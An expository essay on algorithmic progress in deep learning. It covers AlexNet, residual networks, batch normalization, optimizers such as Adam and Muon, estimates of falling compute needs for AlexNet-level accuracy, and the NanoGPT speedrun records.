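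Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall two earlier groups that ran neural networks on special-purpose hardware and matched the best speech systems of their day. They take this as proof that networks were competitive once they had enough processing power, but matching the older methods was not enough to displace them. Deng and colleagues attribute the later success to deeper networks, sensible starting weights combined with much faster hardware, and more output units. The idea of using more output units came from the engineered systems, which already distinguished versions of a speech sound by the sounds around it.

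Pretraining looked essential in 2009 but turned out not to be. Deng and colleagues explain that, with a large amount of labeled speech, it mainly brought the weights to about the right scale, which carefully chosen random weights did more simply. ReLUs and dropout cannot explain the crossover, because they came to speech recognition after it. Dahl, Sainath and Hinton combined the two in a 2013 paper and improved the results on 50 hours of broadcast news, but networks with logistic units had already been ahead for several years. Deng and colleagues call logistic units sensible but not optimal, and say that networks learn much faster with ReLUs.

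The networks also made some of the old engineering unnecessary. Gaussian mixtures work best when the numbers that describe a frame are largely uncorrelated, so engineers had designed a transformation to reduce the correlations. Deep networks did significantly better when they skipped that step and used a less processed description of the sound.

At the time, nobody tested which parts of the 2009 recipe mattered, because training was too slow for the necessary experiments, even on graphics processors. Deng and colleagues describe the recipe as simply the first that worked, based on many intuitive guesses.

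### AlexNet

AlexNet is the best documented of the early victories. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported a top-5 error of 15.3% in the 2012 contest with extra training images, and 16.4% without them.

Like LeCun's network of 1989, it was convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. A kernel that learns to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere, and the layer needs far fewer parameters than one in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel.

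AlexNet's first layer had 96 kernels, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colors. Four more convolutional layers followed, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 kernels. A pooling step after three of the five layers kept only the strongest response in each small neighborhood. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units came next, followed by an output layer that gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Most of the 60 million parameters were in the fully connected layers. Each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters, but removing any one of the five made the results worse.

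The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the kernels on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They trained it on 1.2 million images and predicted that faster processors and bigger datasets alone would improve their results, which would be a move along the scaling curve.

For several ingredients, they measured how much the error fell:

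| Ingredient | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Reduction in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second graphics card, with twice as many kernels | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalizing each unit's response by those of its neighbors | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping the pooling neighborhoods | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random changes to the colors of training images | more than 1 | not given |

Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess. Adding the second card is the only direct test of extra compute in the table, and it reduced error about as much as a small change to the formula for a unit's output did.

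Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked ReLUs as the most important novelty of AlexNet's design, ahead of the use of a second graphics processor. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% several times faster with ReLUs than with tanh units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using tanh units. The test supports a claim about speed, because it measured how quickly a much smaller network fitted its training images. It does not show what error a full-size tanh network would have reached after enough weeks of training.

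"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps and that the network overfitted substantially without it, but does not report how much dropout improved accuracy. The network was also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. According to the paper, overfitting would have required much smaller networks without these altered images. An ordinary processor prepared them while the graphics cards were busy with the previous batch, so this technique added almost no training time.

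In later accounts, the same people give more of the credit to data and compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint that deep networks had needed labeled data and "hugely more computation". Bengio, LeCun and Hinton name the labeled images and the efficient use of several graphics processors as the keys to the victory, and describe AlexNet as basically the kind of network that LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties. But they also list ReLUs among the advances that enabled deep learning to win at object recognition. Both views can be right if ReLUs made training fast enough to fit within the available compute, though in that case compute was not the only cause of the victory.

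### Which ingredients were necessary

The plain digit networks broke the record without ReLUs, dropout or pretraining, but they needed the compute, since the smaller networks in the same series did not break it. They probably also needed the image deformations, but Cireşan and colleagues did not report how their largest network performed without them.

In speech recognition, the networks won without ReLUs or dropout, and pretraining could be replaced. They did need starting weights of a suitable scale, however obtained, and enough compute to train several large layers. The missing experiment would train a network from the early 1990s, with its original shape and starting weights, using the hardware and recordings of 2010. It would show how much compute and data alone could have improved the old method.

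None of the measured ingredients was decisive for AlexNet. It beat the runner-up by 9.8 points with the contest's own images. Removing the second card, the normalization and the overlapping pooling would have reduced its lead by 2.7 points if the separate effects simply add up, so it would still have won easily with half the hardware. Without graphics processors, the five to six days of training on two cards would have become more than a year on a single ordinary processor, assuming the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues measured on a different network and an older card. A large cluster could have finished sooner, and Google was already training networks on one.

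ReLUs, dropout, and the crops and mirror images are therefore the candidates for a necessary invention, because their effects on the final error were not measured. Krizhevsky and colleagues published no full-size run with tanh units and no final error without dropout. A larger labeled dataset might have replaced dropout, and more weeks of training might have made up for the lack of ReLUs. The compute needed also depended on the design, since by 2019 better networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute.

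The evidence on the engineered methods is incomplete too. Hinton says that standard vision systems had leveled off at an error of about 25%, and the scores of the best engineered entries of 2011 and 2012 are consistent with that. But two final scores don't show how the error would change with more compute or data. Nobody gave the engineered methods the same graphics processors and extra training images to see whether they would have kept improving.

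## Normalization, residual connections and optimizers that made more compute usable

AlexNet had eight layers of weights. By early 2015 the best image networks had between 16 and 30, and adding layers had become a standard way to use more compute to reduce error. Later that year, a team at Microsoft Research found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse.

### A deeper network with a higher training error

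In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two "plain" networks, simple stacks of convolutional layers, on ImageNet. The 34-layer network used twice as much arithmetic per image as the 18-layer network but had a higher top-1 error, 28.54% compared with 27.94%.

The deeper network's error on its training images was also higher throughout training, so overfitting was not the cause. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, and the error of one with 110 layers never fell below 60%. Tripling the number of training steps did not solve the problem.

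The deeper network should have been able to do at least as well as the 18-layer one. If 18 of its layers copied the smaller network's weights and the 16 extra layers passed their input on unchanged, the two networks would give the same answers. Weights that good therefore existed, but the training algorithm failed to find them.

He and colleagues checked whether their very deep plain networks trained poorly because the error signal shrank or grew on its way back through the layers. They found that signals had a healthy size in both directions. They guessed that such networks learn exponentially slowly, but left the question open. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still gives the shrinking or growing error signal as the cause.

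### How a residual connection works

Their remedy was to let the input of every few layers skip past them:

y = F(x) + x

A block receives a list of numbers, x. Two layers of weights, with a ReLU between them, compute F(x). The block then adds x to F(x), number by number, and passes the sum through another ReLU. The two layers therefore only have to learn the difference, or residual, between the block's input and the output it should give.

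If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, the layers in a plain network must learn weights that reproduce the input exactly despite the non-linearity between them. A residual block adds its layers' output, F(x), to its input, x, so weights of zero are enough to leave x unchanged. An extra block can therefore start close to passing its input through and learn a small correction. Kaiming He and colleagues found that layers in residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and that the outputs were even smaller in deeper residual networks.

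The connections add no parameters and almost no arithmetic, so the first two rows of this table compare networks of equal size and cost.

| Layers | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Top-1 error, plain | Top-1 error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 | not reported | 21.43% |

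The three largest networks use a three-layer block that uses less compute, so going from 34 to 50 layers also changes the design. The design stays the same from 50 to 152 layers, and the extra compute lowers the error again. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

At 18 layers, residual connections sped up early training but hardly changed the final error. At 34 layers, they lowered the final error by 3.5 percentage points.

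Even with residual connections, adding layers could increase test error. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 110 layers had a test error of 6.43%, while one with 1,202 layers had 7.93%. The deeper network fitted its training images almost perfectly but overfitted, because there were only 50,000 of them. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, a 2019 paper, tested simplified networks and found that going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse without the connections and 1.5 times worse with them. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, which had to be ten times lower for the 44-layer network without the connections.

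### Batch normalization

All of He and colleagues' networks, plain and residual, used a technique that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had introduced a few months earlier. Networks train on small batches of examples, 32 images at a time in Ioffe and Szegedy's main experiment. For each unit, batch normalization takes the weighted sum x that the unit computes for each example, and rescales it using the mean and variance of that sum over the batch:

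x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

y = γ × x̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of the batch's mean and variance, so its output for one image no longer depends on the others in the batch.

If all the weights of a layer grow tenfold, so do x, its mean and its standard deviation, and the normalized value x̂ stays the same. Normalization corrects the size of the signal at every layer, so the scale of the starting weights matters much less. Larger weights also receive smaller updates, which keeps them from growing out of control when the learning rate is high.

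Ioffe and Szegedy tested this on a version of Inception, Google's image network, and counted the training steps needed to reach the original's best accuracy of 72.2%.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% (millions) | Best top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 | 73.0% |
| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 | 74.8% |
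| As in the third row, with logistic units instead of ReLUs | never | 69.8% |

The often-quoted 14-fold saving in training steps compares the first and third rows. Hernandez and Brown describe it as a 14-fold cut in operations, which is nearly equivalent because normalization adds little arithmetic to each step. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of only 2.3. The rest of the saving came with a higher learning rate and other adjustments, such as removing dropout, shuffling the images more thoroughly and distorting them less. But the original network could not have used the higher rate, because its parameters grew until they overflowed. The technique's gain is therefore 2.3 with the old settings and about 14 with settings that required it.

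The last row also shows that normalization, a later invention, could provide much of the benefit that Krizhevsky and colleagues had credited to ReLUs. Inception with logistic units never did better than guessing without normalization, but with it came within about three points of the accuracy reached with ReLUs.

Researchers disagree about why batch normalization works. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that it keeps each layer's inputs stable, so the layer doesn't have to keep adapting as the layers before it change, a problem they called internal covariate shift. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noise made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained much better than that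 network and almost as well as one with normalization and no added noise.

Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The direction of improvement computed at one point then stays accurate farther from that point, so training can take bigger steps. Their measurements and a proof support this, though *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the smoothing follows only under certain conditions. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to training the length and direction of the weights separately.

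The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right. Santurkar and colleagues also found that several other ways of rescaling worked about as well, which suggests that networks needed some way to control scale, but not this particular one.

### Momentum and Adam

An optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight by the learning rate η times its gradient g, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, estimated from one batch. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, v, and moves the weight w by that instead:

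v ← 0.9 × v + g

w ← w − η × v

If the gradient stays the same, v builds up to 10g. If it flips sign at every step, the magnitude of v settles at about 0.53g. Momentum thus speeds up movement in directions where the gradient is consistent and damps zigzags.

Adam, which dates from 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and s for its square, and moves the weight by about η × m / √s, where η is the learning rate. A weight whose gradients are always 0.001 therefore moves as far as one whose gradients are always 1, which helps when gradients differ greatly in size across a network. Adam needs only a few extra operations per weight, although it has to store two extra numbers for each.

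A better optimizer can reach the same loss in fewer steps, which shifts the curve. It can also determine whether a large network trains at all. But it cannot make a network represent something its design rules out, or remove the uncertainty in the data, so it cannot lower the minimum loss that either one sets. Neither limit held back the 34-layer plain network, since good weights existed. A better optimizer might have found them, but He and colleagues instead changed the network so that an existing optimizer could succeed.

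Residual networks could be trained using gradient descent with momentum, so they did not depend on Adam. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) found that this optimizer and AdamW, a variant of Adam, performed similarly on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, with batches of 512 images. With batches of 2,048 and a different loss, they struggled to get gradient descent to converge, and they used LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches. Large batches let more processors work at once, so here the optimizer made more compute usable per day without necessarily reducing the total compute needed for training.

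### Residual networks in Go

Residual connections also helped in Go. AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a policy network to propose moves and a separate value network to estimate who would win. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two into a single residual network with two outputs and learned entirely from games against itself.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million recorded games, to separate the effect of the design from that of the new way of learning. The designs were either plain or residual, and they either used separate networks to choose moves and predict the winner or joined the two into one. Each design then guided the same search program, with five seconds per move. Using residual networks added more than 600 Elo points,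 and joining the two networks added around another 600. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of games.

The residual networks were also deeper, with 20 blocks, or 39 layers, compared with 12 convolutional layers in the plain networks. If the layers were equally wide, the residual networks needed about three times as much arithmetic per position in both training and play. The first 600 points therefore reflect both the connections and the extra depth. Silver and colleagues did not train a plain network with 39 layers or a residual one with 12. The deeper networks won even though the time limit meant they could evaluate fewer positions per move.

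Joining the networks was closer to an ordinary reduction in compute, because one pass replaced two. Silver and colleagues think it mattered more that the shared layers had to learn features useful for both tasks.

### Old designs with new recipes

New designs usually arrive with new training methods, so gains in published scores that seem to come from the design may come from the training. Wightman and colleagues checked this by changing only how they trained ResNet-50, not its design. They blended pairs of training images, lowered the learning rate smoothly and trained the network to predict separately whether each category applied.

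| Training of ResNet-50 | Passes through the data | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 2015 | 90 | 75.3% |
| Common later version | 90 | 76.1% |
| New recipe, short, with smaller images | 100 | 78.1% |
| New recipe, medium | 300 | 79.8% |
| New recipe, long | 600 | 80.4% |

The long version uses nearly seven times as many passes as the original, so part of its gain comes from compute. The short version trains on images with about half as many pixels, so it takes a little under 60% of the original arithmetic. Extra compute therefore doesn't explain its two-point gain over the common version. With the long recipe, ResNet-50 beats a ResNet-152 trained in the old way, which scored 78.3%.

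Changing the training recipe can even reverse a ranking. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. ResNet-50 scored higher with the recipe tuned for it, 79.9% to 79.6%, but DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% when both used the recipe tuned for DeiT-S. When each network is trained with its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by only half a point.

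Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed the network's design as well as its training. A modern training recipe alone raised their ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then borrowed features from transformers one at a time, including larger kernels, fewer non-linearities and a different distribution of layers. They did not borrow attention, the mechanism that relates the patches. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T, a transformer that uses a similar amount of compute. Training accounts for 2.7 points of the improvement and design for 3.2. One of the last design changes made training diverge until Liu and colleagues added more normalization layers.

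These networks were fairly small, and many researchers believed that transformers pulled ahead with more compute. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about four billion labeled images. The loss followed a power law over a 275-fold range of compute. The best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of processor time. Comparable transformers reached 90.2% and 90.3% after an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 hours. The comparison uses hours on a chip that suited NFNets well, so it is less exact than a count of operations would be.

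Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which a footnote defines as one that is expressive enough and propagates gradients stably. Those are largely the properties that good initialization, normalization and residual connections were meant to provide. NFNets omit batch normalization, but they keep residual connections and limit the size of each update in another way. None of these three retraining studies tried a deep plain network. They show that the choice among sensible designs matters less than published scores had suggested, but not how much effort it took to arrive at such designs.

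Even designs that train well can differ in how long they take to train. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention that almost matched the best earlier NFNet in half the training time.

### Did these inventions mainly make large budgets usable?

Patel and Han make this claim about changes to language models, and the residual networks allow a direct test of it in vision. The residual 34-layer network had an error 2.91 points lower than the plain 18-layer one. Adding the connections first lowers the error by 0.06 points, and the extra depth then lowers it by another 2.85. Adding the depth first raises the error by 0.60 points, and the connections then lower it by 3.51. At this scale, almost all of the connections' benefit came from making the extra depth useful, so measuring them on 18 layers misses it.

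The new training recipe shows a similar pattern. Compared with the older results, Wightman and colleagues' short version of it lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network by 1.6 points, made little difference at 34 layers, and raised accuracy by 2.0 points at 50 layers and 2.3 at 152. They had tuned it for 50 layers, so a gentler version might have suited the small networks better.

Hernandez and Brown believe that their method, which tracks the compute needed for one fixed level of performance, understates progress for a related reason. It starts measuring only once some system has reached that level, so it leaves out the inventions that made that level feasible. They guess that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to AlphaGo's strength could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Their method also counts only the final training run, so it misses the failed runs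 that a technique like batch normalization avoids by letting a network train under a wide range of settings.

The claim needs qualifying, however, because the barrier that He and colleagues found was to depth. Earlier in 2015, the same team had published PReLU-net, a plain network (one without residual connections). Its top-1 error was 24.27%, slightly lower than that of the 34-layer residual network in the table. Developers could therefore still improve plain networks in other ways, though often only with much more computation. VGG-16, a plain network from 2014, used about four times as much arithmetic per image as the 34-layer residual network and had an error of 28.07%. Residual connections greatly reduced the arithmetic needed to reach errors that plain networks could also reach, but they were indispensable only for networks much deeper than anyone could otherwise train.

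## The falling compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy

The savings from normalization, residual connections and better training recipes overlap, so multiplying the separate figures does not give the combined effect. Hernandez and Brown measured the combined effect directly by counting the operations that later networks needed to reach AlexNet's level of performance.

### Counting operations to one target

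The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, the score Hernandez and Brown got when they retrained AlexNet and tested it on one central crop of each photograph. The original AlexNet paper gives a higher accuracy, about 83%, but papers differ in how they crop the test images.

For most of the other networks, they took open-source versions of published designs, kept the suggested settings with few changes, and counted the epochs until each network matched the target. An epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. The compute is then

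operations = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

The factor of 3 covers a forward pass through the network and a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs, so its training took about 2.7 × 10^17 operations. EfficientNet-b0, a small network from 2019, used 0.39 billion operations per image and, according to its developers, needed only four epochs. Its training took 6.0 × 10^15 operations, 44 times fewer than AlexNet's.

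The compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would give an 11-fold gain over the same period.

These two factors multiply, because the cost of reaching the target is the number of operations times the cost of each one. New methods cut the number 44-fold and, if Moore's law held, better chips cut the cost per operation 11-fold, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 480. The 44-fold figure excludes hardware gains because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, not dollars or hours. In its summary of the study, OpenAI compares the gain from new methods to inflation in reverse, because an operation could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

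| Network | Year | Epochs to target | Operations per image (billions) | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from less arithmetic per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
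| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but learned so much faster that it used less compute in total. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet, but each epoch took only a fourteenth as much compute. EfficientNet-b0 did more arithmetic per image than ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth as many epochs.

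The table includes only networks that set a new low for compute. ResNet-50 is missing because it needed 8 epochs at 3.86 billion operations per image, only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet. Their designers wanted high final accuracy, and a large network uses more compute than necessary to reach 79.1%. The 44-fold figure therefore mostly reflects progress in small, efficient networks.

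### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown name five likely causes: sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, better sizing and architecture search. The list is tentative because they ran few experiments that removed one feature at a time and relied partly on what each network's designers had credited, and designers have a reason to emphasize whatever is new.

Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between layers. GoogLeNet's designers described it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers attributed their savings largely to a sparser replacement for one kind of dense layer. Hernandez and Brown therefore credit sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving. Dividing ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving by 4.3 leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together.

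This division assumes that the gains multiply, but Hernandez and Brown warn that they may not. For example, Ioffe and Szegedy reported a 14-fold saving from batch normalization and its accompanying changes. Multiplying that by 4.3 would give a 60-fold saving, more than twice ShuffleNet v2's entire saving.

Better sizing means matching the network to the target. EfficientNet's designers adjusted depth, width and image resolution together, and their results suggest savings of fivefold or more over cruder scaling methods. In architecture search, a program tries many designs and keeps the best. EfficientNet-b0, which came from such a search, needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for the search, so it overstates the saving for anyone who would have to repeat the search.

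### Other targets

EfficientNet-b1 matched ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9% about four years later with a tenth of the training compute. That is a halving every 17 months, almost the same pace as for AlexNet's accuracy. The arithmetic needed to run a trained network at AlexNet's accuracy fell at a similar rate, 18-fold in five years.

Training efficiency improved faster in games, though over shorter periods. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched the older program at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later. Its full training run of 700,000 steps took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached the older program's level after 390,000 steps. In Dota 2, a team video game, OpenAI retrained its system OpenAI Five to the same skill with a fifth of the compute, two months after the original had beaten the world champions.

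Hernandez and Brown treat the two game results separately because each mostly shows one laboratory improving its own recent system. Part of the Dota saving is also unrelated to better methods, because the original system had to adapt to changes in the game's balance about every two weeks during its ten months of training. Translation also improved faster than image recognition.

### How firm the 44-fold figure is

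Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the compute saving depends heavily on AlexNet's last epochs. The network reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, the estimate would have been a 30-fold saving.

EfficientNet-b0 needed only four epochs, so the saving is also sensitive to small changes in that number. A fifth epoch would have lowered it to about 35-fold. For this test, the model's developers had also cut the warm-up, an initial period with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one.

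The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. The newer networks used a smoother schedule, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, while AlexNet kept its original one. The comparison may be fairer than this suggests, because the target was AlexNet's own final accuracy, which a smoother schedule would probably have changed little.

Other choices made the saving look too small. Hernandez and Brown believe their AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original, so the 2012 network probably needed more compute than they counted. They also did little to tune the newer networks for quick early learning, and more tuning could only have increased the saving.

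These errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The compute needed plausibly fell by a factor of at least about 30, with no clear upper limit. The conclusion that methods improved at least as fast as Moore's law holds after all of these corrections.

### How much the target matters

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that the measured rate depends on the target. If the target is easy, a little extra compute lets old networks reach it, so better methods look unimportant. An old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so in that case better methods seem to explain almost everything. They illustrate this with their statistical model of published image networks.

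| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Months for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

A halving every 0.7 months would reduce the compute needed more than 100,000-fold in a year. This figure probably results from the form of the model, which multiplies a term for compute by a term for data. Neither term can exceed 1, so a given dataset limits accuracy however much compute a network uses. With the constants that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the limit for a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's images is about 86%. As the target accuracy approaches that limit, the compute that the 2012 method would need grows toward infinity, and so does the apparent progress.

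Well below the limit, the choice of target makes much less difference. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by only about a third, so most of the tenfold variation comes from the last row.

Hernandez and Brown had the same concern, and their 17-month result for ResNet-50's accuracy partly addresses it. However, the result compares only two networks. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is also about 76%, within the range where the table predicts little change, so the result doesn't resolve the concern for targets near the frontier.

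The two studies disagree more about the pace. At roughly AlexNet's accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time about half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted their model to published results, leaving out reimplementations and networks from architecture search. But their overall estimate has a wide uncertainty range that easily includes 16 months.

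### What happened before AlexNet

Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy leaves out the inventions that first made that accuracy reachable, which is why ReLUs and dropout are not among the five causes.

Hernandez and Brown argue that these uncounted inventions were probably worth more than the counted ones. Including them would require knowing how much compute the methods of 2011 needed to reach 79.1% accuracy. Nobody knows this, and an engineered method that had stopped improving might never have reached that accuracy.

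They support the argument with an extreme case. Early enough in the history of a hard problem, the only way to solve it is brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Replacing brute force with a practical method saves an astronomical amount of compute, far more than any later refinement. They infer that methods may often improve faster before anyone achieves a new capability than afterward, and suggest that new capabilities could reflect compute savings of 100-fold or more. On this view, 44-fold may be far too low an estimate of the progress in image recognition over the period.

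The extreme case shows that the total saving in compute since brute force was huge, but not when it happened. Researchers may have made most of it long before 2012, since LeCun's convolutional network recognized digits in 1989. The 100-fold figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Estimating the true number would require scaling curves for the older methods, and Hernandez and Brown recommend such curves where a single ratio would be meaningless.

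The 44-fold saving measures how much the compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy fell after learned methods had taken the lead on ImageNet, so it can't show whether compute or invention gave them that lead.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The largest reduction through 2018 in the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy was 25-fold, with ShuffleNet v2. Multiplying the two figures gives their estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. By this estimate, matching the largest runs of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 run.

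The paper describes this part as more speculative than the rest. The factor of 25 comes from small image networks, but the paper applies it to training runs hundreds of thousands of times as large, many of them for systems that play games or process language. The product is exact only if the curve shifted in parallel and by the same amount in all these fields.

Hernandez and Brown think 25 is more likely too low than too high, because methods for other tasks improved faster and the figure leaves out new capabilities. The other factor, the growth in training compute, may be too high for a typical system. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for milestone systems grew fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have risen about 4,000-fold in six years, and multiplying that by 25 would give only about 100,000.

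In powers of ten, compute contributes 5.5 to the original estimate and better methods contribute 1.4, so methods account for a fifth of the growth. Adding the suggested factor of 100 for new capabilities would raise their share to 38%. Hernandez and Brown leave open whether hardware or algorithms contributed more, because the split depends so heavily on this unmeasured factor.

### A race to train a small GPT-2

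Since 2024, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a much more detailed record of the same kind for language models. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They all use eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the fastest run to reach a fixed loss wins.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets a target loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8%, averaged as a geometric mean. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target.

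Because the hardware stays the same, cheaper or faster chips cannot produce a record. But the contest measures time, so it counts gains from faster code and less precise arithmetic, which Hernandez and Brown excluded. The table gives selected records, and those through January 2025 come from Jordan's list.

| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions |
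| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| October 14, 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Squared ReLUs, more normalization, some starting weights set to zero |
| November 6, 2024 | 8.2 minutes | More skip connections, limits on extreme outputs |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a tool for computing selected parts of attention |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Changes to attention and the optimizer |
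| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Dozens of small improvements |
| 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Table of word sequences, less precise arithmetic, fewer layers |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a 37-billion-token collection of text |

Many of these changes continue the work on image networks, with better non-linearities, normalization, skip connections and optimizers. The best-known invention of the race is an optimizer called Muon. Like gradient descent with momentum, it keeps a running total of past gradients, but it treats the total for each layer as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. If the matrix factors into U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon uses roughly U × Vᵀ. Computing the factors exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates U × Vᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan reports that a model learns about 1.5 times as much from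 each example with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon takes less than 2% more time.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, used an AI coding tool to classify the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Most of the speedup therefore came from updating a dated baseline with published methods.

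The yearly rate of progress depends on the date assigned to that baseline. Measured from May 2024, a 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead treats the baseline as representative of 2019 and estimates that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year through 2026. That is close to Hernandez and Brown's result of 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

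The same essay uses AI models to estimate that the number of operations behind each record fell almost as fast as the training time. Faster code and similar savings made training only about 1.1 times faster. Jordan's figures for early 2025 are consistent with this, since training time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of training text about 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion.

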